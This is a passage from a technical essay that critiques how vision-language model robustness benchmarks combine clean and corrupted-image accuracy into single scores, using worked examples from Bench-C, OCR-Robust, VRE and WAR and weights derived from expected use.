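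Testing only questions that are sensitive to corruption makes differences between models easier to see. Suppose two models answer all 1,000 questions in a pool correctly on clean images, and only 200 of those questions are sensitive to corruption. If one model then misses 60 of the 200 and the other misses 100, their accuracy drops by 6 and 10 points on the whole pool but by 30 and 50 points on the sensitive questions. Both tests give the same evidence that the second model is worse, a difference of 40 questions, but the smaller test needs a fifth of the computing time. For Bench-C, selection reduces the number of corrupted images per model from 380,000 to 80,655.

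Because the questions were selected this way, the size of the drop no longer indicates how often a user would see a failure. The selection also shifted the mix of subjects towards web pages, maps, charts and other images with fine detail. Sui and colleagues state that Bench-C is "not an estimate of natural failure prevalence". They found that the selected questions also produce unstable answers in the 13 larger models they tested, so the selection doesn't only reflect quirks of the three small models. But a question that produces unstable answers in small models may be easy for a much stronger model, and the selection would miss questions that are difficult only for strong models.

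Testing a random sample of the discarded questions would give a better estimate of a model's drop on the original pool. Qwen2.5-VL loses 11.5 points on Bench-C. If it lost one point on the discarded 79%, its drop on the original pool would be about 3.2 points.

### Broad coverage or a list for each use

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) try to avoid a narrow selection by covering as much as possible. Their benchmark, MLLM-IC, crosses 40 corruption types with 34 abilities, such as recognising objects or judging spatial relations. Each corruption has five severities. Where a parameter has no natural upper limit, the researchers set the highest severity at the point where people can only just recognise the image.

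Broad coverage doesn't settle the weights, as two of the models on a smaller version of the test show. The paper's supplement gives these accuracies for groups of corruptions:

| Corruption group | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| Compression | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Noise | 60.2 | 63.9 |
| Weather | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| Geometric changes | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| Overall, as reported | 62.7 | 62.2 |
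| Plain mean of all nine groups | 61.9 | 62.9 |

LLaVA-1.5 is slightly ahead in the reported overall figure, but GPT-4o is ahead if each of the nine groups counts equally. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The results for individual groups are more useful for choosing a model, since LLaVA-1.5 leads by 4.5 points on blurred images and GPT-4o by 4.2 points on geometrically changed ones.

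The supplement also compares artificial motion blur with real blur in 4,913 photos, using FID, a measure of how far apart two sets of images are in a neural network's representation. The distance from the photos with real blur is 15.9 for the artificially blurred photos and 22.9 for the sharp ones. Qiu, Kan and colleagues call the artificial corruptions a faithful approximation. That seems generous, because adding the blur reduced the distance by less than a third, and they tested only one corruption.

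DeepBench, the framework of Koddenbrock and colleagues, chooses corruptions to suit the domain where the model will be used. GPT-4o picked corruptions ten times for each of six domains, and a majority vote determined the final list for each domain. The choices look sensible. For example, GPT-4o selected cloud cover for satellite images and never selected rain for medical ones.

GPT-4o is prompted to say which changes would be useful for data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to make a model more robust. It isn't asked which problems occur in the domain or how often. A corruption that is rare in practice can therefore get the same weight as one that affects half of all images. Agreement between ten runs shows that GPT-4o answers consistently, but its answers could still be wrong about what a hospital's scanner does.

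The ranking of the tested models depends on the domain. ALIGN has a lower (better) mean corruption error than SigLIP on handheld food photos (1.92 against 2.21), but SigLIP has the lower error on faces (1.14 against 1.20). However, Koddenbrock and colleagues changed the images and the task along with the corruptions, so these results can't show how much the tailored lists contributed to the change in ranking. To find out, they would have to run a general list of corruptions on the same images and compare the rankings.

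## Formulas that combine the two results

Once a tester has settled what goes into perturbed accuracy P, there are still several ways to average it with clean accuracy C. The usual candidates are the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, here with weight $w$ on C:

$$M_A = wC + (1-w)P$$

$$M_G = C^{\,w}\,P^{\,1-w}$$

$$M_H = \frac{1}{\dfrac{w}{C} + \dfrac{1-w}{P}}$$

All three formulas give the same score when C = P. When C and P differ, the arithmetic mean is the highest and the harmonic mean is the lowest.

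### What a clean point is worth

The practical difference between the means is how many points of P make up for one lost point of C. That exchange rate is the ratio of the score's two partial derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial M/\partial C}{\partial M/\partial P} = \frac{w}{1-w}\left(\frac{P}{C}\right)^{q}$$

Here $q$ is 0 for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric and 2 for the harmonic. Here are two invented models with $w$ = 0.5, an unbalanced one with C = 90 and P = 45 and a balanced one with C = 66 and P = 62:

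| Mean | Unbalanced: score | One clean point is worth | Balanced: score | One clean point is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.5 | 1.00 | 64.0 | 1.00 |
| Geometric | 63.6 | 0.50 | 64.0 | 0.94 |
| Harmonic | 60.0 | 0.25 | 63.9 | 0.88 |

The unbalanced model scores higher on the arithmetic mean and lower on the other two. Under the harmonic mean, its developer could sacrifice almost four points of clean accuracy for each point of perturbed accuracy gained without lowering the score. As $q$ increases, the score approaches the lower of the two accuracies, which is normally P.

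With equal weights, the harmonic mean equals the arithmetic mean minus a penalty for the drop:

$$M_H = \frac{C+P}{2} - \frac{(C-P)^2}{2(C+P)}$$

Because the drop is squared, small drops have little effect. The seven most accurate models on Bench-C lose between 6 and 12 points, and their penalty is at most about half a point. Phi-4 comes third, ahead of SAIL-VL, on all three means. The choice of mean matters much more for adversarial results, where models can lose nearly all their accuracy.

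*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. Averaged over 16 image datasets, the original CLIP gets 69.8% right on clean images and 0.0% under a strong adversarial search. TeCoA, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images, gets 49.6% and 48.2%. With adversarial accuracy as P and equal weights, TeCoA scores 48.9 on the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, while CLIP scores 34.9 on the arithmetic mean and zero on the other two. A tester who cares mostly about clean images could still rank CLIP first with the arithmetic mean by giving C a weight above about 0.70, but CLIP's geometric and harmonic means stay at zero for any weight on C below 1.

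Scores that depend so heavily on the lower number also depend heavily on how the tester measured it. When Nie and colleagues used Square, a search that doesn't need access to the model's internals, and a smaller limit on perturbation size, CLIP scored 26.9% on the perturbed images. That raises its arithmetic mean from 34.9 to 48.4 and its harmonic mean from zero to 38.8.

Multiple-choice questions cause the opposite problem, because guessing keeps P well above zero and so reduces the harmonic mean's penalty for a low P. Suppose one model has C = 80 and P = 35 and another has C = 50 and P = 45, on questions with four options. The first has the higher harmonic mean, 48.7 to 47.4. After subtracting the 25 points of chance accuracy from each C and P, the second scores higher, 22.2 to 16.9. The same subtraction doesn't change the order under the arithmetic mean, because it lowers every model's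 mean by 25 points.

Averaging percentage changes instead of points also alters the exchange rate. *PushPull-Net* (2024), a study of image classifiers, scores a model by its relative reductions in clean error and in mean corruption error, compared with a baseline:

$$R_{\text{net}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{E_0 - E}{E_0} + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{mCE}_0 - \mathrm{mCE}}{\mathrm{mCE}_0}\right)$$

With $\beta$ = 1, one point of clean error counts as much as 2.81 points of corruption error, because the baseline's corruption error was 2.81 times its clean error. Setting $\beta$ to 2.81, which *PushPull-Net* also considers, ranks models by the unweighted sum of the two errors.

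### Harmonic and geometric means in published work

In research on image classifiers, the harmonic mean of clean and adversarial accuracy is called the *natural-robustness ratio*. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced it, explaining that a high value means a model does well on both and a low value suggests it favours one over the other. But a model can also score low by doing equally badly on both, since 30% on each gives a ratio of 30%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports the ratio alongside the arithmetic mean, so readers can at least see whether the two differ.

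For VLMs, *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmonic mean to compare ways of adapting CLIP. The paper is about *adversarial prompt tuning*. Prompt tuning replaces the words around the label in CLIP's texts, such as "a photo of a", with learned vectors, and the adversarial version learns them from adversarial images. The paper's method, ADAPT, is meant to extend the resulting robustness beyond the classes seen in training.

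On ImageNet, ADAPT reaches 41.34% on clean images and 12.02% on adversarial ones, for a harmonic mean of 18.62. A variant that also learns prompts for the image side reaches 38.20% and 12.22%, for a harmonic mean of 18.52. The variant's clean accuracy is 3.1 points lower and its adversarial accuracy 0.2 points higher, yet its harmonic mean is only 0.1 lower. At these accuracies, a gain of about 0.09 adversarial points offsets the loss of one clean point, so an adversarial gain of 0.3 would have been enough for a tie, though few users would knowingly accept that trade.

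In their main experiment, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of four accuracies, clean and adversarial on both the classes seen in training and new ones. These are averages over 11 datasets for ADAPT, for APT (an earlier prompt-tuning method) and for TeCoA with handwritten prompts. The arithmetic and geometric means follow from the published accuracies:

| | TeCoA | APT | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
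| Seen classes, clean | 44.5 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Seen classes, adversarial | 14.6 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| New classes, clean | 42.2 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| New classes, adversarial | 16.1 | 11.0 | 15.7 |
| Arithmetic mean | 29.4 | 31.8 | 35.5 |
| Geometric mean | 25.8 | 27.0 | 31.7 |
| Harmonic mean | 22.7 | 22.5 | 28.1 |

ADAPT scores at least as high as APT on every row, so it scores higher under any of the means. Whether APT improves on TeCoA depends on the formula. Compared with TeCoA, APT gains 14 clean and 13 adversarial points on seen classes but loses 12 clean and 5 adversarial points on new ones. The harmonic mean puts APT slightly below TeCoA, mostly because of the 5 adversarial points it loses on new classes, where accuracy is lowest. One more adversarial point on new classes would raise ADAPT's harmonic mean by 0.8, compared with 0.05 for one more clean point on seen classes.

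A further comparison adds two stronger kinds of adversarial search. The published scores match a harmonic mean of six accuracies. Only two of these are clean accuracies, and three are adversarial accuracies on the same new classes. Those three are close together for every method, so the mean counts nearly the same result three times.

The geometric mean is useful when the two results have different units. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses it to combine clean accuracy with the average *certified radius*, the size up to which changes to an image are proven not to alter the classifier's prediction. The scale of the radius is a convention. If a tester doubles every radius, every geometric mean rises by the same factor and the models keep their order, whereas an arithmetic mean could reorder them. C and P are both accuracies on the same questions, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

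### Higher clean accuracy should not lower the score

A score meant to tell people which model is better should meet a minimal requirement. If C rises and every perturbed accuracy stays the same, the score should not fall:

$$C' > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad S(C', P) \ge S(C, P)$$

The same should hold for a rise in P with C fixed. All three means meet this *monotonicity requirement*, but retention, effective robustness and a ranking by smallest drop don't, which becomes a problem when one of them is included in an overall score.

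It may seem that multiplying retention by clean accuracy would solve this, by giving credit for both ability and stability. But

$$C \times R = C \times \frac{P}{C} = P.$$

The product is simply perturbed accuracy, and clean accuracy gets no separate credit. More generally, if a score multiplies powers of the two,

$$C^{a} R^{b} = C^{a-b} P^{b},$$

so clean accuracy counts in a model's favour only if $a$ is larger than $b$. If $b$ is larger, clean accuracy counts against it. The formula looks as if it contains two separate merits, but C is in both of them, once as a factor and once as a divisor.

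Adding C and retention instead of multiplying them doesn't reliably help. With P fixed, their average, both as fractions, falls as C rises whenever P is greater than $C^2$. For example, if a model's C improves from 0.70 to 0.75 while P stays at 0.60, its average falls from 0.779 to 0.775.

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), a benchmark of chemistry and mathematics questions with blurred, faded, cropped or rotated images, also divides by clean accuracy. Its Robustness Corruption Index averages four measures of degradation, so a higher value is worse. The first is $1 - P/C$, and the others concern confidence, the variety of the model's answers and the kinds of failure. If P stays at 48% while C improves from 60% to 80%, the first term rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and, with the other terms unchanged, the index gets worse by 0.05. This is consistent for a measure of degradation, and Rehman and Shafique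 also plan to plot robustness against task performance. But a reader who chooses the model with the lowest index could choose one that is worse on clean images and no better on corrupted ones.

Their second index is for images that are cropped further at each step, starting from one side. Two of its five terms are the accuracy lost since the clean image and the accuracy lost since the previous step, each as a share of the earlier accuracy. At the first step, the previous image is the clean one, so the two terms are practically equal and the index counts that loss twice.

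### The Corruption Robustness Index

The most explicit recent attempt at a combined score for VLMs comes with OCR-Robust, the benchmark of questions about text in images by Cheng and colleagues. Their *Corruption Robustness Index* (CRI) is the cube root of clean accuracy times mean retention times worst-case retention. With $A_{\min}$ as the lowest accuracy under any condition and accuracies as fractions, it is

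$$\mathrm{CRI} = \sqrt[3]{C \cdot \bar{R} \cdot \frac{A_{\min}}{C}}, \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{KS}\sum_{k,s}\min\left(\frac{A_{k,s}}{C},\,1\right).$$

The first and last factors multiply to $A_{\min}$, so clean accuracy cancels out there. It remains only inside $\bar{R}$, as a divisor. Raising C while the perturbed accuracies stay the same therefore can't raise the index, and normally lowers it. Without the cap at 1, $\bar{R}$ is P/C, and the index becomes

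$$\mathrm{CRI} = \sqrt[3]{\frac{P \cdot A_{\min}}{C}}.$$

A model with C = 0.80, P = 0.60 and a lowest accuracy of 0.50 scores 0.721. If its clean accuracy improves to 0.90 and nothing else changes, its score falls to 0.693.

Cheng and colleagues wanted the index to balance "baseline capability, average retention, and worst-case risk". They chose a geometric mean because it penalises a model that does well on one factor and badly on another, and so keeps high clean accuracy from hiding poor robustness. The index goes further than this, because high clean accuracy makes a loss lower the index more. It doesn't reward baseline capability in its own right. If two models have the same retentions, the one with the higher C gets a higher index only because it also answers more perturbed questions correctly.

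The published results include four pairs in which one system is better on clean accuracy, mean perturbed accuracy and lowest accuracy, and still gets the lower index. The better system comes first in each pair:

| Images | System | C | P | Lowest | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and photos | Gemini-3-Flash | 80.7 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 0.901 |
| | Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking | 79.1 | 78.9 | 73.7 | 0.902 |
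| Documents and photos | GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 59.7 | 0.816 |
| | Llama-4-Scout | 67.8 | 63.7 | 58.8 | 0.821 |
| Documents and photos | PaddleOCR with GPT-5.1 | 52.9 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 0.711 |
| | Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.8 | 46.2 | 39.2 | 0.714 |
| Charts and tables | Llama-4-Scout | 59.7 | 51.7 | 42.4 | 0.716 |
| | InternVL3.5-14B | 55.5 | 50.6 | 40.9 | 0.720 |

The order of the first pair, GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Scout, determines which model ranks first on documents. The differences in the index are tiny, and the 95% intervals that Cheng and colleagues calculate for these two models overlap almost completely. But GPT-5.2 scores about 7 points higher on clean images and 4 points higher on perturbed ones, so it is hard to see why the index should put them nearly level, with Llama-4-Scout slightly ahead.

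P and the lowest accuracy in this table are approximate because they are clean accuracy multiplied by the published retentions. If capping retention at 1 removed some gains over clean accuracy, the true P would be higher than this product. However, Cheng and colleagues don't seem to have applied the cap to each condition, as their formula requires. Their intervals for mean retention reach 1.028, but the mean of capped values can't exceed 1.

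Across all 18 systems, the index adds little to the lowest accuracy alone. Mean retention on documents ranges only from about 0.90 to 1.00, so it rarely changes the order. The index and the lowest accuracy rank the systems differently only in the three document pairs above, where the index puts the worse system first, and on charts and tables, where four systems change rank, none by more than two places. A reader who wants the worst case could look at the lowest accuracy directly, which is easier to interpret.

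The retention scores in the index can also make an improvement look like a weakness. Cheng and colleagues asked three models to reason step by step, using visual chain of thought, instead of answering at once. They concluded that this improves clean accuracy but not worst-case robustness. On charts and tables, it lowers Qwen3-VL-8B's worst-case retention from 0.632 to 0.594, but raises its worst-case accuracy from about 31% to 45% and its clean accuracy from 49% to 76%. Size has a similar effect in the InternVL3.5 family. On documents, the 38B model has lower worst-case retention than the 14B model (0.794 versus 0.838) but higher worst-case accuracy (about 50% versus 47%).

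### Qwen and Gemini on charts and tables

The index and the ordinary means disagree most usefully about two strong models on the 330 questions about charts, tables and geometry diagrams:

| | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| C | 78.18 | 71.52 |
| P | about 69.7 | about 70.1 |
| Lowest accuracy | about 48.8 | about 61.5 |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 74.0 | 70.8 |
| Harmonic mean, equal weights | 73.7 | 70.8 |
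| Corruption Robustness Index | 0.758 | 0.845 |

The two models have nearly the same perturbed accuracy, since the 0.4-point difference is about one question. A weighted average therefore ranks Qwen higher when $w$ exceeds about 0.05, though the exact threshold hardly matters because it depends on that one question. The index ranks Gemini far higher.

Most of the disagreement comes from the lowest accuracy. The index is the cube root of a product, so its logarithm splits into separate contributions from P, the lowest accuracy and C. Gemini's higher lowest accuracy accounts for 71% of its lead, its slightly higher P for 2%, and its *lower* clean accuracy for the remaining 27%.

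The first reason is a good one, because someone whose charts often look like those in Qwen's worst condition would get 13 more correct answers per hundred questions from Gemini, if that condition is also Gemini's worst or close to it. The last reason is poor, because Qwen's index would rise from 0.758 to 0.781 if it got 22 more clean questions wrong and so matched Gemini's clean accuracy, which would benefit no user.

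### Can a penalty for a larger gap be justified?

The harmonic mean penalises imbalance in that it ranks a model with C = 80 and P = 60 below one with 70 and 70. This is easy to defend, because the second model is better on perturbed images, and a user may care more about those. The Corruption Robustness Index can also rank a model with 90 and 60 below one with 80 and 60, when both have the same lowest accuracy. That ranking needs a different defence, because the first model is more accurate on clean images and no less accurate on perturbed ones.

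A steep fall in accuracy may be a sign that a model will do worse under untested conditions. A model that goes from 90 to 60 under moderate blur may depend on fine detail and get much worse under heavy blur, while one that starts at 80 may be levelling off. The tester can check this for a particular model by adding a higher severity. The general evidence is against this pattern, since models with higher clean accuracy usually do better under natural shifts too.

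Another argument for penalizing a large gap is that a company may rely on a model too much when photos get worse, after seeing it score 90% on sharp scans. A large gap does make that mistake more serious, but publishing the perturbed score P prevents it more directly than lowering the model's score.

The gap may also matter for fairness. People with old phones send worse photos, so a service that works much better for people with new phones treats its users unequally. An organisation could reasonably want to limit that inequality. But a score that falls when C rises penalises an improvement for people with new phones even if results for everyone else stay the same, and the easiest way to close the gap is to make the service worse for people with new phones. The organisation could instead set a minimum for P or a separate limit on the drop, which would not hide which model is more accurate.

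None of these arguments seems strong enough to justify building the penalty into a score for choosing models. A small change to the index would keep most of what Cheng and colleagues wanted, by using the accuracies themselves instead of retentions:

$$\sqrt[3]{C \cdot P \cdot A_{\min}}$$

This formula is still a geometric mean, so a weak worst case still lowers the score, but a rise in any of the three accuracies now raises it. GPT-5.2 would beat Llama-4-Scout on documents, 0.672 to 0.633, and the other three reversed pairs would also be ranked correctly. On charts and tables, Gemini would still lead Qwen, 0.676 to 0.643, but now only because of its better worst case. The scores would also be easier to interpret, since a model that gets half of the questions right under every condition would score 0.50, rather than the 0.79 it gets on the published index.

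## Where the weights come from

All the averages in the previous section contain a weight $w$ on clean accuracy, but the formulas don't specify what it should be. Researchers have taken weights from expected use, convention, the judgement of a benchmark's designers, numerical optimisation and users themselves. Only expected use ties the weight to something a tester can measure.

### Expected use

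Suppose a share $q$ of the images that a model receives in use is degraded. Its expected accuracy is then

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,P,$$

so $w = 1 - q$. If one photo in ten is bad, clean accuracy should get a weight of 0.9.

This treats all errors as equally serious. If an error on a degraded image costs $k$ times as much as one on a clean image, the expected cost per image is proportional to

$$(1-q)(1-C) + q\,k\,(1-P).$$

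The model with the lowest cost is the one with the highest $(1-q)C + qkP$. Dividing by the sum of the two coefficients makes the weights add up to 1:

$$w = \frac{1-q}{(1-q) + qk}$$

With $q$ = 0.1 and $k$ = 5, $w$ is 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. Here are the clean weights for some other values:

| Share degraded (q) | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
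| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The same reasoning applies to the weights for the separate conditions inside P. Each condition's weight should be proportional to how often the condition occurs times how much harm an error under it causes. A plain mean over conditions is right only if that product is the same for all of them.

To estimate $q$, someone has to look at a random sample of real images. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, did this for 39,181 photos that blind people had sent to VizWiz, an app that describes images or answers questions about them. Five crowdworkers judged each photo, and a label counted if at least two chose it. 51.6% of the photos did not get the label "no flaws", which suggests a $q$ of about 0.52.

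The exact figure depends on the definition, though. Bad framing alone affects 55.6% of the photos, which is more than 51.6% because two workers can see a flaw in a photo where two others see none. Of all photos, 14.8% were too poor for the workers to recognise the content. Those don't belong in P, since a perturbation has to leave the question answerable. Without them, $q$ falls to about 0.45 and $w$ rises to 0.55 if all errors are equally bad.

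The VizWiz photos also show how much a benchmark's mix of corruptions can differ from the flaws found in a particular use. ImageNet-C has no corruption that corresponds to bad framing, the most common flaw, or to rotation, which affects 17.5% of the photos. Even a perfect $q$ doesn't help much if P averages over the wrong conditions.

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) report accuracies for a similar use in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. They tested four VLMs on 1,859 product photos from VizWiz. The best, GPT-4.1, correctly identified 98% of the products in photos without quality problems and 75% in photos with them. With $q$ = 0.45, its expected accuracy is about 88%. This estimate is probably a little low, because the researchers counted a photo as low-quality only if at least four of five workers had flagged a problem, so milder cases are missing. For the same reason, their split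 of 729 good and 1,130 bad photos is not an estimate of $q$.

### What an error costs

The cost ratio $k$ is harder to estimate. The harm an error does usually depends on the question, and a wrong answer about medicine is dangerous whether or not the photo was sharp. So $k$ differs from 1 only if bad photos tend to come with more serious questions, or if errors on them are harder to notice or correct.

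Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, whose answers give reasons both to raise $k$ and to lower it. One described a tool that identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which the person's husband is very allergic. Others said that rounded containers such as eye-drop bottles are hard to photograph, which would make bad photos more common for some medicines and raise $k$. However, 63% usually need two or three photos to get the information they want. If the model detects that a photo is too blurred and requests another, the user loses a minute or two, and $k$ could be below 1. But more than half rarely or never check the output on products with a sighted person, so many errors may go unnoticed.

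An organisation that already uses a VLM could estimate $k$ from its own records by sorting a sample of errors by image quality and comparing their average cost. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, suggest two other ways to find out what users of language models value. The first is to ask what they would pay for an improvement in one property with everything else unchanged. If a company would pay €2,000 for one more point of clean accuracy and €1,000 for one more point of perturbed accuracy, $w$ is 2/3, and there is no need to estimate $q$ and $k$ separately. The second is to infer preferences from the models people use, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that usage figures are rarely public and that people may choose without full information.

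The main objection to expected-use weights is that they suit only one use. Hospitals, delivery firms and blind people with phones all use public leaderboards, and no single $q$ is right for all of them. The share can also change after deployment, for example when an app starts telling people how to hold the camera. Still, a weight based on a rough $q$ seems better than one based on nothing, because readers can at least see the assumption behind it and disagree.

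### Equal weights and accidental ones

When testers have no information about use, they often give C and P half the weight each. This is simple and avoids any suspicion that they chose the weights to favour a model. But equal weights are right only if $qk = 1 - q$. If one photo in ten is degraded, for example, an error on a degraded photo has to matter nine times as much as an error on a clean one. For the VizWiz photos, with $q$ near one half, equal weights are about right if both kinds of error matter about equally.

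Other weights arise by accident, when a tester averages over all conditions and counts the clean images as one of them. Bench-C, the test set of Sui and colleagues, has 95 corrupted conditions, so including the clean result in the average gives it a weight of 1/96, or about 1%. A model could then offset a 95-point loss on clean images by gaining an average of one point on corrupted ones. With $k$ = 1, this weight would suit a user who receives 95 bad photos for every good one. Adding more corruptions to the benchmark would lower the clean weight further, even if the model were used in the same way.

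Ishmam and colleagues seem to have pooled clean and perturbed results in this way in their visual question answering benchmark, which has 14 corruptions at five severities. They report an average accuracy for each model and corruption. For the model ViLT under shot noise, it is 57.6%, which matches the mean of six results, one clean and one for each severity. The five severities alone average 54.9%. Clean images therefore have a weight of one sixth in what looks like a measure of perturbed accuracy. This makes the reported relative drops a sixth smaller than they should be, for example about 8% instead of 9% for ViLT, but it doesn't change how the models rank by relative drop.

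Mean corruption error (mCE) gives no weight to clean accuracy. Saxena and colleagues compute it as an equal average over their 49 perturbation types and recommend it for ranking models by robustness. Their worst-case drop and severe-failure rate are for judging deployment risks. Using separate metrics for these purposes is sensible, as long as nobody treats the mCE ranking as a ranking of overall quality.

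### A designer's choice of five measures

Designers of a benchmark can also set weights according to what they think matters, as the organisers of the RoboSense contest did when they gave its two phases weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Ishmam and colleagues go further and build a score from five measures of how errors change with severity. With $E_0$ as a model's error rate on clean images and $E_1$ to $E_5$ as its error rates at the five severities of a corruption, the measures are:

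| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| First drop | $(E_1 - E_0)/E_0$ |
| Range of error | $(E_{\max} - E_{\min})/E_{\min}$ |
| Error rate | slope of the straight line that best fits $E_0$ to $E_5$ |
| Average error | mean of $E_0$ to $E_5$ |
| Average difference | mean of $E_1$ to $E_5$, minus $E_0$ |

The measures have different ranges, so the researchers rescale each one. The lowest value across all models and corruptions becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. They then average each measure over corruptions. The *Visual Robustness Error* (VRE) is the weighted sum of these averages, with a default weight of 0.2 for each measure, and a lower VRE is better.

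These are the results for ViLT, a small model from before the current generation of VLMs, and LLaVA-13B:

| | ViLT | LLaVA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 71.3 | 79.8 |
| Accuracy over the five severities (%) | about 65 | about 71 |
| First drop | 0.053 | 0.195 |
| Range of error | 0.467 | 0.756 |
| Error rate | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Average error | 0.343 | 0.275 |
| Average difference | 0.066 | 0.087 |
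| VRE | 0.230 | 0.290 |

ViLT has the best VRE of the six models tested, and Ishmam and colleagues call it the most robust. But LLaVA-13B is more accurate than ViLT on clean images and under all 70 corrupted conditions, so it would give more right answers on any mix of these images.

The choice of measures causes this, more than the weights. Only average error measures how often a model is wrong, and the other four measure how much worse it gets. First drop and range of error also divide by an error rate, which is small for a good model. A loss of five points at the lowest severity gives a first drop of 0.17 for ViLT and 0.25 for LLaVA-13B, only because LLaVA-13B makes fewer errors on clean images. As with the Corruption Robustness Index, a model can improve its VRE by answering more questions about clean images incorrectly.

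Equal weights of 0.2 also don't guarantee equal influence, because the rescaling depends on which models are in the test. One of the six, PNP, has an error rate of 35.2% on clean images, 57.0% after the slightest change in brightness, and 58.8% after the strongest. The large jump between the first two figures suggests that the clean figure came from a different set-up. PNP has by far the highest average error, so it sets the top of that scale. Without it, a given difference in average error would count about two thirds more, and ViLT's lead over the smaller LLaVA-7B would shrink from 0.028 to about 0.01.

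Users can change the weights by giving each measure a preference score $p$, which a softmax function turns into weights:

$$W_m = \frac{e^{p_m}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j}}$$

If someone rates one measure a point higher than the other four, its weight is 0.40 and theirs are 0.15 each. If the gap is four points, its weight is 0.93, so rating average error 5 out of 5 and the rest 1 almost removes the rest from the score, perhaps unintentionally. Ishmam and colleagues show the results with a weight of 0.6 on each measure in turn, and LLaVA-13B comes first only when that measure is average error. Based on the published figures, it ties with ViLT when average error has a weight of about 0.4.

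They also suggest putting more weight on first drop and average error if a model will meet only slight corruption, and on range of error and error rate if corruption will gradually get worse. The first piece of advice is half right. At the lowest severity LLaVA-13B gets about 76% right and ViLT 70%, so a user who expects slight corruption should choose LLaVA-13B, but its first drop is almost four times ViLT's. That user could compare the models' accuracy at the lowest severity instead. Ishmam and colleagues concede that an analytical justification of their measures is "challenging due to the subjectivity inherent in robustness evaluation". Some subjectivity is unavoidable, but it doesn't justify preferring a model that is worse under every condition.

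### Weights from optimisation

Pathak and colleagues used an algorithm to set the weights in LR0.FM, their test of 66 model versions on 15 datasets of shrunken images, because a ranking based on equal weights barely reflected some of the datasets. When they ranked the models by average retention over all datasets at 16 by 16 pixels, the ranking had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking on ImageNet alone, but only 0.26 with the ranking on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The models rank in much the same order on most of the datasets as on ImageNet, so the few exceptions have little effect on the average.

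Their *Weighted Aggregated Robustness* (WAR) is a weighted mean of each model's retention scores, damped near chance:

$$\mathrm{WAR} = \frac{\sum_d w_d\,\Gamma_d}{\sum_d w_d}$$

Here $\Gamma_d$ is the damped retention on dataset $d$. The algorithm searches for the weights $w_d$ that maximise

$$0.95\,(\rho_{\text{V2}} + \rho_{\text{DTD}}) + \rho_{\text{A}} + \rho_{\text{EuroSAT}},$$

where each $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the overall ranking and the ranking on one dataset. The four datasets are ImageNetV2, DTD (textures), ImageNet-A (photos chosen because an ordinary classifier got them wrong) and EuroSAT. These are some of the results:

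| Dataset | Weight | Share of total | Correlation, equal weights | Correlation, WAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 1.00 | 22% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.97 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Aircraft types | 0.82 | 18% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DTD | 0.51 | 11% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | 0.16 | 3% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Food101 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The correlation rises for EuroSAT and ImageNet-A and falls for the other 13 datasets, so the average drops from 0.89 to 0.87. Three datasets now make up more than 60% of the score. Four others have a weight of 0.01, although the paper gives 0.1 as the lowest weight allowed.

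There is some reason to give ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch less weight. All three test the same thousand categories, so counting each dataset fully would give those categories too much influence on the score.

Agreement between rankings does not measure a dataset's importance. EuroSAT gets the largest weight because its ranking is unusual, which can have several causes. The dataset may test an ability that the others miss, or it may be sensitive to something trivial, such as the wording of the label texts. If someone added a dataset with randomly assigned labels and included it in the objective, the algorithm would fit the weights to its ranking too. A company that sorts photos of meals would be using a score based 22% on satellite images and 0.2% on Food101.

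The optimisation also depends on human judgement. Pathak and colleagues picked the four datasets and the factor of 0.95 by trying different combinations, and another objective would have given other weights. The weights can change a score substantially. At 16 by 16 pixels, two versions of CLIP, ViT-L/14 and RN50, retain 25.7% and 10.0% on average, but their WAR scores are 18.2 and 17.2. Damping can only lower a score, so RN50's increase from 10.0 to 17.2 must come from the weights.

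Pathak and colleagues reuse the weights fitted at 16 by 16 pixels for larger images. The weights still help at 32 by 32, but at 64 by 64 and above the correlations are the same as with equal weights. Pathak and colleagues write that WAR "may not reflect the true robustness" and is better suited to comparing models, and they report the equally weighted average alongside it.

The weights apply across datasets, so they don't help to choose between C and P. Within each dataset, the score is still a ratio of the two accuracies. One could run the same kind of search for the $w$ at which the combined ranking agrees best with both the clean and the perturbed ranking, but that value would be the same for a user with 2% bad photos as for one with 50%.

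### Letting users choose

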